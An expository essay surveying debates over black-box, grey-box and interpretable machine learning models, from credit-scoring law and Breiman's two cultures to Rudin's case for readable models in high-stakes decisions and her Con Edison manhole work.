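# Black-box, grey-box and interpretable models: what counts as an adequate explanation of a useful machine learning system

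## What makes a model opaque, partly inspectable or interpretable

A machine learning model is a mathematical rule whose numbers a computer has adjusted until the rule's outputs fit a set of past examples. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and physicists to speed up simulations. Many work well even though nobody, including their developers, can explain simply how they get from input to output. A large literature on "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI" covers what people can do about this and when they need to.

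An applicant gives a bank her income, debts and payment history, and the bank refuses her a loan because a model scores her below the bank's cutoff. If she asks why, the bank could give her the model's complete formula, name the two or three facts that lowered her score most, or tell her what would have had to be different for the loan to be approved. It could also show her that most past borrowers with her score defaulted, which wouldn't explain how the model produced the score but would give her a reason to take it seriously.

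Lawmakers have chosen differently among these answers. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), applied that duty to models of any complexity. It also cites the official reading that a lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB withdrew the circular, which is separate from Regulation B, in May 2025, along with the other guidance documents covered in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. European law requires more. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held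 that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. From January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers the data behind an AI refusal and let them correct it, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

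### What a trained model is

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function f_θ(x) that takes a measurement x and returns a prediction, using parameters θ determined from earlier data. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is a model with one parameter. Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025), in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, describe two steps in building a model. People choose a family of functions, and then an algorithm searches that family for the parameter values that minimise a loss, which measures the gap between the model's outputs and the recorded outcomes.

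FICO, the American credit-score company, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason, according to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs to a total s and converts the total to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In an invented example, s starts at 2, and the model subtracts 1.5 if the applicant's debts are high, subtracts 0.8 for each late payment and adds 0.3 for each account in good standing. An applicant with high debts, two late payments and three good accounts gets s = 2 − 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.9 = −0.2, or a 45% chance of repaying. A bank with a 50% cutoff would refuse the loan. Anyone with a calculator can check this result, and can also work out that one fewer late payment would have raised s to 0.6 and the probability to about 65%.

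A neural network can do the same job. It passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the output, called its activation. Large networks have billions of weights. Each step is about as easy as the scorecard's arithmetic, but no single number gives how much a late payment changes the score. Its effect passes through many units and depends on everything else in the application.

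### Secrecy, size and mismatch

Even a simple scorecard is opaque to an applicant if the bank keeps it as a trade secret. Ordish and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, distinguish this kind of opacity from the kind that remains after full disclosure. Publishing the scorecard would remove the secrecy, though there may be commercial objections to doing so.

A model can be too large to follow even when its owner publishes it. In the strictest sense of transparency that Lipton considers, a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. This becomes impossible in any family of models once there are enough inputs or rules, so a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even in a tree with a huge number of branches, however, each case may pass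 through only a few. An applicant then needs to follow only her own path, but someone checking the whole tree for discrimination has to read all of it.

The remaining difficulty is a mismatch between a model's quantities and the concepts people think with. The units in the middle of a network don't have names, as the features in the scorecard do. Gambhir and colleagues point out that a physicist can inspect the filters and activations of an image network and still struggle to connect them to anything physically meaningful. Simple models can mislead in this way too. Ordish and Hall repeat Christoph Molnar's example of a house price model that includes both floor area and number of rooms, and gives the number of rooms a negative weight. The weight is negative because, among houses of equal area, those with more rooms have smaller ones, and buyers in that market prefer bigger rooms. It doesn't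 mean that larger houses with more rooms sell for less.

Opacity also depends on the observer. Some participants in the roundtables behind Ordish and Hall's report disliked the term "black box" because they thought any model is interpretable to an observer with enough expertise and information. That may be true in principle, but it is little help to users with limited time, such as a loan officer who has ten minutes. It is also not well established which models ordinary users can understand. Ordish and Hall cite experiments in which people generally found decision trees, rules and tables comprehensible, but the experiments recorded people's impressions without testing their understanding.

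### From black box to interpretable model

People can see the inputs and outputs of a black-box model but cannot follow how it turns one into the other, because the process is secret or too complex. An interpretable model, which some writers call a white-box or glass-box model, lets a person follow how it computes each output. Grey-box models lie in between.

| Example | Usual label | What a person can follow |
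|---|---|---|
| Hooke's law (a spring's force is its stiffness times its extension) | Interpretable | Everything, including the physical meaning of the one fitted number |
| A credit scorecard or a short decision tree | Interpretable | The contribution of each input, or the path of yes-or-no questions |
| A generalized additive model, which adds up one separate curve per input | Interpretable | The curve for each input |
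| Known equations with a learned correction | Grey-box | The equations, but not the correction |
| A deep neural network with public weights | Black-box, or grey-box where researchers can read some internals | Any single step of arithmetic, but not the route as a whole |
| The same network behind a query interface | Black-box | Inputs and outputs only |

A single scale from black box to white box can't show both where a model's knowledge came from and whether a person can understand the model. Engineers traditionally used the first criterion, calling a model white-box if it came from theory and black-box if it came from data. Boos and colleagues observe that usage has drifted towards the second, and that the two criteria can classify the same model differently. The finite element method, which divides a structure into many small pieces and solves physical equations across them, comes from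 theory but can become too complex to follow, while a decision tree comes from data but remains readable. Boos and colleagues therefore place models on two axes, one for complexity and one for the balance of theory and data, and call the finite element method "human-grey" and the decision tree "data-grey". The distinction is useful because it shows that a model can be faithful to physics and still opaque.

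"Grey-box" is also a confusing term because it refers to partial structure in engineering and partial access in auditing. An engineer may know the equations for a machine's motion but not for its friction, and use a learned component to model the friction. Physics-informed machine learning similarly builds physical laws into a model that otherwise learns from data. For audits, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. White-box access covers all the weights and activations and the ability to train the model further. The paper classifies access to source code, training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box"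 access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), however, counts source code and training procedure as part of white-box access.

A system can be a black box in the access sense but not in the readability sense, or the reverse. An auditor who has every weight of a large neural network has white-box access to it, but the model is still a black box in the readability sense. The refused applicant has at best black-box access to the bank's scorecard, although she could read it in a minute if the bank showed it to her.

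### One word for several properties

None of these terms has an agreed definition. Lipton argued in 2016 that "interpretable" can refer to several different properties, and that calling a model interpretable means little until the speaker specifies which one. *Simulatability* is the strict sense above, in which a person can work through the whole model. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges on a unique solution, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. A model may have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a linear model with heavily processed inputs is still algorithmically transparent but is no longer decomposable, which is why Lipton denied that linear models are always more interpretable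 than deep networks.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as being able to explain something, or present it, in terms that a human can understand. Many later writers have used this definition. They noted that there was little consensus on how to measure it and criticised researchers for relying on knowing it when they saw it. Because the definition refers to a human, they wanted tests that involve people. The most demanding kind measures whether explanations help real users with a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A simpler kind gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. The simplest kind uses no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of inputs in the model, so it is only as good as the earlier evidence that the proxy tracks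 what people understand.

The vocabulary has not settled since. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by specialists, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for them. In 2026, Gambhir and colleagues used "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. The same year, in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues used "interpretability" for insight into the data and "explainability" for insight into the model, which is nearly the reverse.

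A *local* explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal of a particular applicant, while a *global* explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Local explanations cannot simply be combined into a global one. Lipton's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

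An interpretable model's explanation is built in, because the calculation that produces the score also explains it. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate procedure after training. It may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the contribution to the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change.

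An explanation that is separate from the model's calculation may not match it. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, and *plausibility* is the degree to which it seems reasonable to a person. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and another produced verbal reasons for them. The second model was trained to reproduce human players' explanations, so its reasons could sound right without having much to do with how the first model chose. Lipton notes that people also give plausible but unfaithful explanations, as when admissions officers cited "leadership" for decisions that journalists and social scientists traced to race or gender.

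Regulation B requires a lender's explanation to be faithful to the reasons its system used. If the system marked an applicant down for the age of her car, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. Ticking the nearest reason on a standard form does not satisfy the rule if the system used a different one.

### What an explanation is for

Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where either errors do little harm or people trust the system after long study and use. They think explanation is needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. This differs from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can put a number on the error in a missile's estimated position, but a bank that wants to lend fairly may have no formula for fairness. Lipton similarly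 concludes that people ask for interpretations when a good score on test data does not measure everything they care about.

What they then want from an explanation varies a good deal.

Developers and auditors use explanations to look for errors and discrimination that their tests have missed, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. They mostly need global explanations, and these must be faithful. For this purpose, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none because it can hide a fault.

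A doctor at the bedside has to decide quickly whether to accept or override a single prediction, and the model's average accuracy is not enough to decide that. Lipton points out that it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many, because a person can correct the model only in cases the person would have got right. An explanation serves this purpose if it helps the doctor recognise those cases.

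To contest a decision, a refused applicant needs a claim she can check. If the reason given is "two late payments" and she paid on time, she can produce the bank statements. Lipton adds that there must be some way to change the decision once she has shown the claim to be false. Applicants also use reasons to improve their scores. According to Lipton, a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before, which leaves her no better able to repay. If enough borrowers do this, the score becomes a worse predictor of repayment.

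*Learning about the world.* A scientist may care less about the model than about what it has learned from the data. Inspecting the model yields hypotheses at best, because most models learn associations, not causes. Gambhir and colleagues hold that a scientific discovery requires people to understand the model's structure and connect it to existing knowledge. However, they accept an opaque surrogate (a fast imitation of a slow simulation) as long as it reproduces the simulation and physicists know where it fails.

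Kim and Doshi-Velez, in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, count empirical performance, interpretable models and post hoc inspection among the ways to hold an AI system to account. Each has defenders who treat it as the main justification for relying on a model, as does a fourth approach, the study of a network's internals. Some hold that people may rely on a system without anyone knowing how it works if it does well against real outcomes on new cases, in tests that can extend to randomized trials. Others hold that important decisions need a model simple enough to read, and that developers should look for one in the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given kind that fit the data about equally well. Defenders of post hoc explanation would keep the opaque model and use a separate procedure to explain its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to work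 out what a trained network computes by studying its units and weights, sometimes beginning with probes, which are small models that predict some property from the network's activations.

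## The view that tested performance is enough

The claim that tested performance is enough can mean that a good record on new cases justifies using a model, or that such a record gives scientists what they want from a theory. The statistician Bradley Efron illustrated the difference in 2001. A post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly. Peter Gregory, a Stanford medical researcher, wanted to predict which hepatitis patients would die, but also to understand the disease. The claim about use is easier to defend, and a good argument for it may give little support to the claim about science.

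### Breiman's two cultures

Efron was commenting on an article by Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had earlier spent thirteen years as a freelance consultant. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the larger one, which he put at 98% of the profession, begin by assuming how the data were produced. They might assume that a professor's salary is a weighted sum of her publications, teaching record and so on, plus random noise. They then estimate the weights and treat them as facts about the world. Members of the smaller culture treat the process that produced the data as unknown. They look for any function that predicts outputs from inputs and judge it by its errors on cases held back from training.

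Breiman had learned the second approach from his clients. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which compounds contained chlorine without paying chemists to examine the mass spectrum of each one. Breiman used 25,000 compounds of known structure to build a decision tree and another 5,000 to test it. The tree was about 95% accurate. He didn't have to assume a statistical law for how spectra arise, but he needed a good deal of chemistry to write the 1,500 yes-or-no questions from which the algorithm built the tree.

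Breiman argued against the larger culture that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism. They apply to nature only if the model imitates nature well, and the usual checks are poor at detecting when it doesn't. He once simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, and standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Several models can also pass the same checks but lead to different conclusions about which inputs matter, which he called the Rashomon effect. He concluded that accuracy on held-back cases is the better measure of how closely a model resembles nature. He thought that accurate black-box models could also provide better information about the world, which is a much stronger claim than that prediction is enough for use.

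His main example was the hepatitis data, which had 19 measurements for each of 155 patients, 32 of whom died. He compared logistic regression with a random forest, a method he had developed that builds many partly randomized decision trees and combines their predictions by vote. To find out which measurements the forest relied on, he shuffled the values of one measurement at a time among patients that a tree had not been trained on and recorded how much the error rose.

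| Method | Error on held-back patients |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 measurements | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, only the two it ranked highest (7 and 11) | 22.9% |
| Random forest, all 19 measurements | 12.3% |
| Random forest, only measurement 12 or only measurement 17 | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression, only measurement 12 | 15.7% |

The two measurements that logistic regression ranked highest did worse by themselves than predicting that everyone would survive. The forest picked out measurements 12 and 17, and either one gave it most of its accuracy. They are highly correlated, so each can stand in for the other. Breiman thought this explained an earlier result by Efron and Persi Diaconis. They had repeated a variable selection on 500 resampled versions of the data and found that none of the variables originally selected was chosen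 in more than 60% of them.

The example makes a persuasive case for using the forest to select variables, but a weaker one for needing an opaque model. The forest classified about eight more patients in 155 correctly than logistic regression on all 19 measurements. Once the forest had identified measurement 12 as important, logistic regression on that measurement alone did better than logistic regression on all 19, and a doctor could quickly understand the simpler model.

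In his printed comment, David Cox, whose model of survival times is a standard tool in medicine, disagreed with the main argument of Breiman's article. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black-box approach can be better when the cases to be predicted closely resemble the data, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions. Cox's example was what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used X-rays 10% less. The available data may bear on this only indirectly, and the answer then depends on some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about such cases, and recommended combining the available data with subject knowledge and scientific common sense. This concession is important because it limits the argument from performance to conditions like those of the test.

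Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put more effort into tuning the new method. He also pointed out that most statistical surveys are ultimately meant to identify causes. Breiman replied that the more accurately a model predicts, the more one can trust the variables it picks out. That is reasonable when comparing two models of the same data, but accurate prediction doesn't show that those variables are causes. A blood test may predict death well because it detects liver damage, but a drug that changed only the test result would not help the patient.

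Researchers in causal inference have since suggested a way to keep Breiman's methods and meet this objection. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a UCLA blog, described his support for algorithmic prediction as justified, given current knowledge of how to combine machine learning with causal models. The causal model specifies what to estimate, and the algorithm estimates it. Robert Kass was more critical in *The Two Cultures*, written twenty years after Breiman's article. He thought Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole by putting prediction ahead of explanation.

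Breiman defended complex models by comparing them with modern physics. He wrote that general relativity is much harder to understand than Newton's theory, and that physicists accept this and extract what information they can. But a difficult theory isn't necessarily opaque, and general relativity has a derivation with no counterpart in a forest of a hundred trees. Physicists derived the theory from first principles and can connect its terms to known quantities, which is why Gambhir and colleagues class it, along with Newtonian gravity, as both interpretable and explainable.

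### Chomsky, Norvig and theories of language

Linguists and computer scientists had a similar argument a decade later. At an MIT symposium in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Noam Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models trained on language data. Chomsky answered that their developers used a notion of success new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He compared this to studying bees by filming many swarms and analysing the footage statistically. This might predict the next swarm better than a bee scientist could, but the scientist wouldn't care, because she runs experiments to find out how bees navigate and communicate. Chomsky argues that scientists look for explanatory principles, and that a model fitted to raw data is not a scientific success because it supplies none.

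Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, but thought people could still learn from where it succeeds and fails, and from how its performance changes with more data. He denied that accurate description was a new goal for science. He reviewed one issue of *Science*, one issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged every item to be more about accurate modelling than about insight. He admitted that his judgements might be biased. The survey is weak evidence in any case, since a paper that reports a measurement may be interesting because of the theory behind it.

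Norvig's better argument is that language may not have a simple theory. In one of Chomsky's frameworks, a few settings account for the differences between languages. One setting, on for Spanish and off for English, determines whether speakers may drop a pronoun, as in "tengo hambre" for "I'm hungry". But English speakers drop pronouns too, for instance in "can't complain". Norvig sees languages as products of biological evolution and cultural change, full of accidents, and expects any accurate description to need many parameters and probabilities. If he is right, a theorist who insists on simplicity will end up with an inaccurate theory.

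Norvig's spelling example supports part of each side's case. He tested "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of English text. "I before E" alone gives the right order 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words such as "science", "society" and "species". A table with the frequency of every four-letter sequence could be far more accurate, but it would not concisely explain how English spelling works. Norvig says a model that did so would need to include sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from. So spelling does have an explanation, although it is much longer than the rhyme.

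Norvig also corrected a technical claim. In 1957 Chomsky had argued against statistical models of grammar by noting that neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred, yet only the first is grammatical. Fernando Pereira later trained a statistical model on newspaper text and found that it gave the grammatical order a probability about 200,000 times higher. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books published before 1955, which could not contain Chomsky's sentence, and got a ratio of about 10,000. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* largely shared Norvig's reaction to Chomsky.

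These results show that a statistical model can distinguish sentences that Chomsky thought it could not, but they don't show that the model explains grammar. They also don't support opaque models in particular, since some models Norvig defends, such as grammars that attach a probability to each rule, have rules that a person can read. If language has no simple theory, linguists may have to work with models they can't follow, but that would not make those models a form of understanding.

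### Arguments for relying on opaque systems

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled account of its mechanism. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) recounts how the philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models by comparing them with medicine. He argues that medicine has often lacked theories that explain why its treatments work, and people are imperfect at explaining their own decisions, so it makes little sense to hold AI to a higher standard. Less accurate models also lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. London concludes that doctors should not put explainability ahead of accuracy in fields where they know little about the underlying causes. This argument gives structural engineers, who understand why bridges stand up, no reason to stop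 explaining their designs.

Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

However, the comparison with drugs gives this view only limited support. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't, while an accuracy score on stored records measures only how often a model's output matches the recorded answer. A model could score very well but not help patients because doctors ignored it. A trial of the model in use, which London also asks for, is a closer parallel.

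Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for this view on Twitter in February 2020. He asked readers to suppose that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The argument is that patients want above all to be cured and the AI surgeon cures more of them, so more patients would die if it were banned.

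Most people would probably not want such a ban. But the example assumes that the cure rates are known and apply to the person choosing. A patient with a rare tumour needs to know the cure rate for tumours like hers, which may differ from the average. Hinton's patient also chooses for herself, and the surgery is meant to benefit her. Someone refused a loan did not choose the bank's model, and accurate predictions of default mainly benefit the bank.

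In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) criticizes the demand for interpretability. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical feature provides it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and can often achieve these in other ways. She concludes that they should discuss those goals directly. According to Buijsman, she holds that a sufficiently reliable process can justify a belief without an explanation, and that auditors can find discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups.

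Krishnan adds that describing what happens inside a network may not justify its output at all. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of her article, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparison with a person who is asked why she gave an answer and describes how her neurons are firing.

Krishnan's advice to start from the goal is sound, but some goals require an explanation. Group statistics may show that a bank refuses women more often than similar men, but they don't give a refused applicant a reason she can contest. Krishnan's approach allows for this case, since it only requires people to say what the explanation is for. She says her article does not make a decisive case for giving up the concept.

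Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's *computational reliabilism* is the most developed account of why an opaque system's outputs deserve belief. It builds on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They argue that some algorithms are such processes and that people can establish this without following the computation. A reliable system's recommendation may therefore justify a doctor in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right. Buijsman quotes them as saying that their theory deals with opacity in an unusual way, since "it makes no attempts to solve it".

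Durán's notion of reliability includes a good record, but also formal methods, the competence of experts and the research culture in which people built and maintained the system. Buijsman shows why these additions matter with the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on an accuracy test, but it would still fail Durán's standard because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also weakens the slogan that performance is enough, because anyone applying the theory has to know whether the inputs are a sound basis for predicting the output, which a test score doesn't establish.

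Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but replies that a model's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. He describes an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the prediction of a system that was right 86% of the time. People with the system's help were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for those without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate assistant spent less time on the task and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

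This is a serious problem for anyone who infers good decisions from a model's test score. It doesn't yet show that people need explanations, because the two comparisons varied only whether people had help and how accurate that help was. A defender of tested performance can respond by testing the recruiter and the assistant together. Buijsman's proposal is also compatible with using opaque models. He wants organisations to design the work so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the model, which rules out jobs that consist of checking its outputs. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical literature similarly finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

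### Prediction and scientific understanding

Norvig gives an example of what a perfect test record can leave out. When the US Supreme Court meets, each justice shakes hands with every other. One person might keep a table of the total number of handshakes for any attendance from zero to nine, while another uses the formula n(n − 1)/2, where n is the number of justices present. Both are always right for the existing court, so no test on it could distinguish them. If Congress adds a tenth justice, the formula gives 45, but the table has no entry. Only the person with the formula can explain why the totals are what they are. Cox made much the same point about X-rays.

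Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding the world *with* a model, and reports the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that scientists already know enough about machine learning models for the second. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. She compares a network that classifies skin lesions with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs. Dermatologists have plenty of independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer. There is no comparable evidence connecting facial structure to sexual orientation, and the second network may be responding to grooming or the choice of photograph. Both are deep networks and about equally opaque, so if only the first helps people understand its subject,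 opacity can't be the reason.

The comparison is strong, and it explains why Durán requires expert knowledge as well as accuracy. But the evidence that reduces link uncertainty comes from outside the network, so it isn't obvious how much the network adds to dermatologists' understanding. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Sullivan's conclusion depends on what "understanding" means. They accept it for a weak kind of understanding, but argue that scientists' poor grasp of deep networks limits their ability to use them for the harder task of explaining why something happens.

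A related dispute is whether scientists can trust each other's results when those results depend on opaque AI. Inkeri Koskinen argues that such trust is rational only if someone can describe, on request, the basis on which the data were classified and take responsibility for it, which nobody can do with an opaque classifier. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that people can still take appropriate responsibility for such a system, and that Koskinen overlooks how similarly opaque humans are. An astronomer who sorts galaxies by eye may also be unable to state her criteria fully, but her colleagues still use her catalogue.

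Gambhir and colleagues take a stricter view of physics. They write that models which are neither interpretable nor explainable "have a questionable role in science" and are often better used as tools or assistants. Their examples include proprietary language models whose internals users cannot access. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is extremely difficult to interpret but scientifically valuable. They answer this apparent counterexample by saying that its developers built in biological knowledge. Parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation, and the model uses this to predict the shape.

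Gambhir and colleagues also conjecture that any model with apparent scientific value must have some aspect that is explainable or partly interpretable. This would be difficult to refute, since scientists can usually find some connection between a successful model and what they already know. It also demands little of a model, which brings their position closer to Sullivan's than it first appears. Both want independent knowledge that connects the model to its subject, although Gambhir and colleagues also want some grasp of the model's structure. A biologist can use a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold to choose her next experiment, which may confirm the shape, but she will still have to look elsewhere to learn why the protein folds that way.

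## The view that important decisions need models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that a good test record isn't enough when a mistake can damage someone's health or take away their freedom. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she rejects the common remedy of building a second model to explain the black box, and wants developers to build a model that people can read instead. She asks this only for important decisions. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and five co-authors make exceptions for advertising and for tasks whose results a person can check afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart in a scan.

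### Rudin's argument

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a black box and uses a simpler model to explain the scores. If the simpler model always gave the same scores, the bank could use it instead of the black box. Wherever their scores differ, the explanation is wrong. In Rudin's example, an explanation matches the black box 90% of the time, so it is wrong 10% of the time. She concludes that people can't rely on such an explanation and that it gives them no reason to trust the black box.

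The bank could run both models on every application and withhold the explanation whenever they disagree. But the two models could still agree for different reasons, which is a second problem Rudin raises. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again usually rely on age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanatory model could reproduce the predictions by using race even if the original never did. Rudin thinks journalists wrongly concluded in this way that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, depends on race.

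Rudin's argument is strong against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but weaker against narrower claims. The counterfactual "One fewer late payment would have got you the loan" leaves out almost everything about the model, but it may still be exactly true, and the bank can check it by changing the input and running the model again. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual doesn't help anyone combine the model's output with information the model lacks. These are good reasons to think a judge needs more than a counterfactual, but they don't show that the counterfactual is false.

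A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. If a risk score comes from a black box, she has to guess whether it already counts the seriousness of the crime. If she can read the formula behind the score, she can check, and allow for the seriousness herself if the formula leaves it out.

Rudin also points out that complicated models give people more chances to enter the wrong data. If a clerk fills in forms with 130 answers each and gets each answer wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. With five answers, about 5% will. But this is an argument for models with fewer inputs, which can still be black boxes.

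Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid organisations to deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would make them report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Companies currently have little reason to look for such models, because it's hard to charge for a formula that fits on a card. The effect of either rule depends on how often an interpretable model is accurate enough, and Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She and her co-authors respond similarly to Hinton's choice between an opaque robot surgeon and a less successful human one. They write that nobody would face this choice once someone built an interpretable robot surgeon. They had no example of one, and based their optimism mainly on experiments with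 image recognition.

### The New York power grid

Rudin came to her view while working with Con Edison, the company that runs New York City's electricity network. Worn insulation on underground cables can catch fire and make manholes smoke or explode, and the company wanted to know which manholes to inspect first. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) describes the available records, some of which dated from the 1880s. The best source on past failures was more than 150,000 "trouble tickets" that dispatchers had typed in their own shorthand, with over 38 spellings of "service box".

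Rudin says in an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), that the black box she tried first was "a disaster" and led her to suggest repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who helped her find faults in both the models and the data. She says accuracy then rose well above anything the black boxes had reached.

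Steve Ierome, the most experienced of the engineers, thought that minor incidents at a manhole were a warning of serious ones. The researchers couldn't read the tickets at first and didn't trust them, but Ierome was right, and a manhole's past incidents became some of the most useful inputs. The team built a tool to assemble a "report card" on any manhole, with its past incidents and inspections. Radeva, Rudin and colleagues (2009), in *Report cards for manholes*, write that a single case study had previously taken several days and was still incomplete. The team used the cards to remove outliers and inputs that only appeared to be predictive. In a later blind test in the Bronx, the team ranked manholes using data from before mid-2008, and the top 10% of the list accounted for 44% of the serious events in 2009.

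Rudin's earlier accounts suggest that simple models performed about as well as complex ones, although the 2026 account makes it sound as if they did better. In 2018 she wrote that algorithms applied to the same fixed data differed by at most 1%, and AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022) reports her saying that the team found no difference in performance between the most basic models and the most powerful. So the improvement came mostly from better data, and a black box trained on the corrected data would probably have improved as well. The case is good evidence that readable models help experts find errors during development, but weaker evidence that the final model has to be readable.

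The ranking came from a weighted sum of roughly a hundred variables, too many for the engineers to keep in mind, and the report cards let them examine it one manhole at a time. Developers could print a similar history next to a black box's output, but they couldn't simply look up how much each entry had counted towards that output.

### How readable models work

An algorithm that fits an ordinary model looks for the fewest errors. To get a readable model, developers add a penalty for size, so that the algorithm minimises

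fraction of cases wrong + λ × size of the model,

where size may be the number of rules, branches or nonzero weights. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm will add another rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error.

A *scoring system* is a weighted sum with few inputs and small whole-number weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reproduces one that doctors can use to decide whom to test for sleep apnea:

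| Patient characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | a further 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A patient with more than one point screens positive. A reader can work out the whole policy from this table. For example, every man of 60 or over screens positive, while a woman of that age screens positive only if she also has hypertension or a body mass index of at least 40. A doctor who suspects that the score misses too many women can see which number to question.

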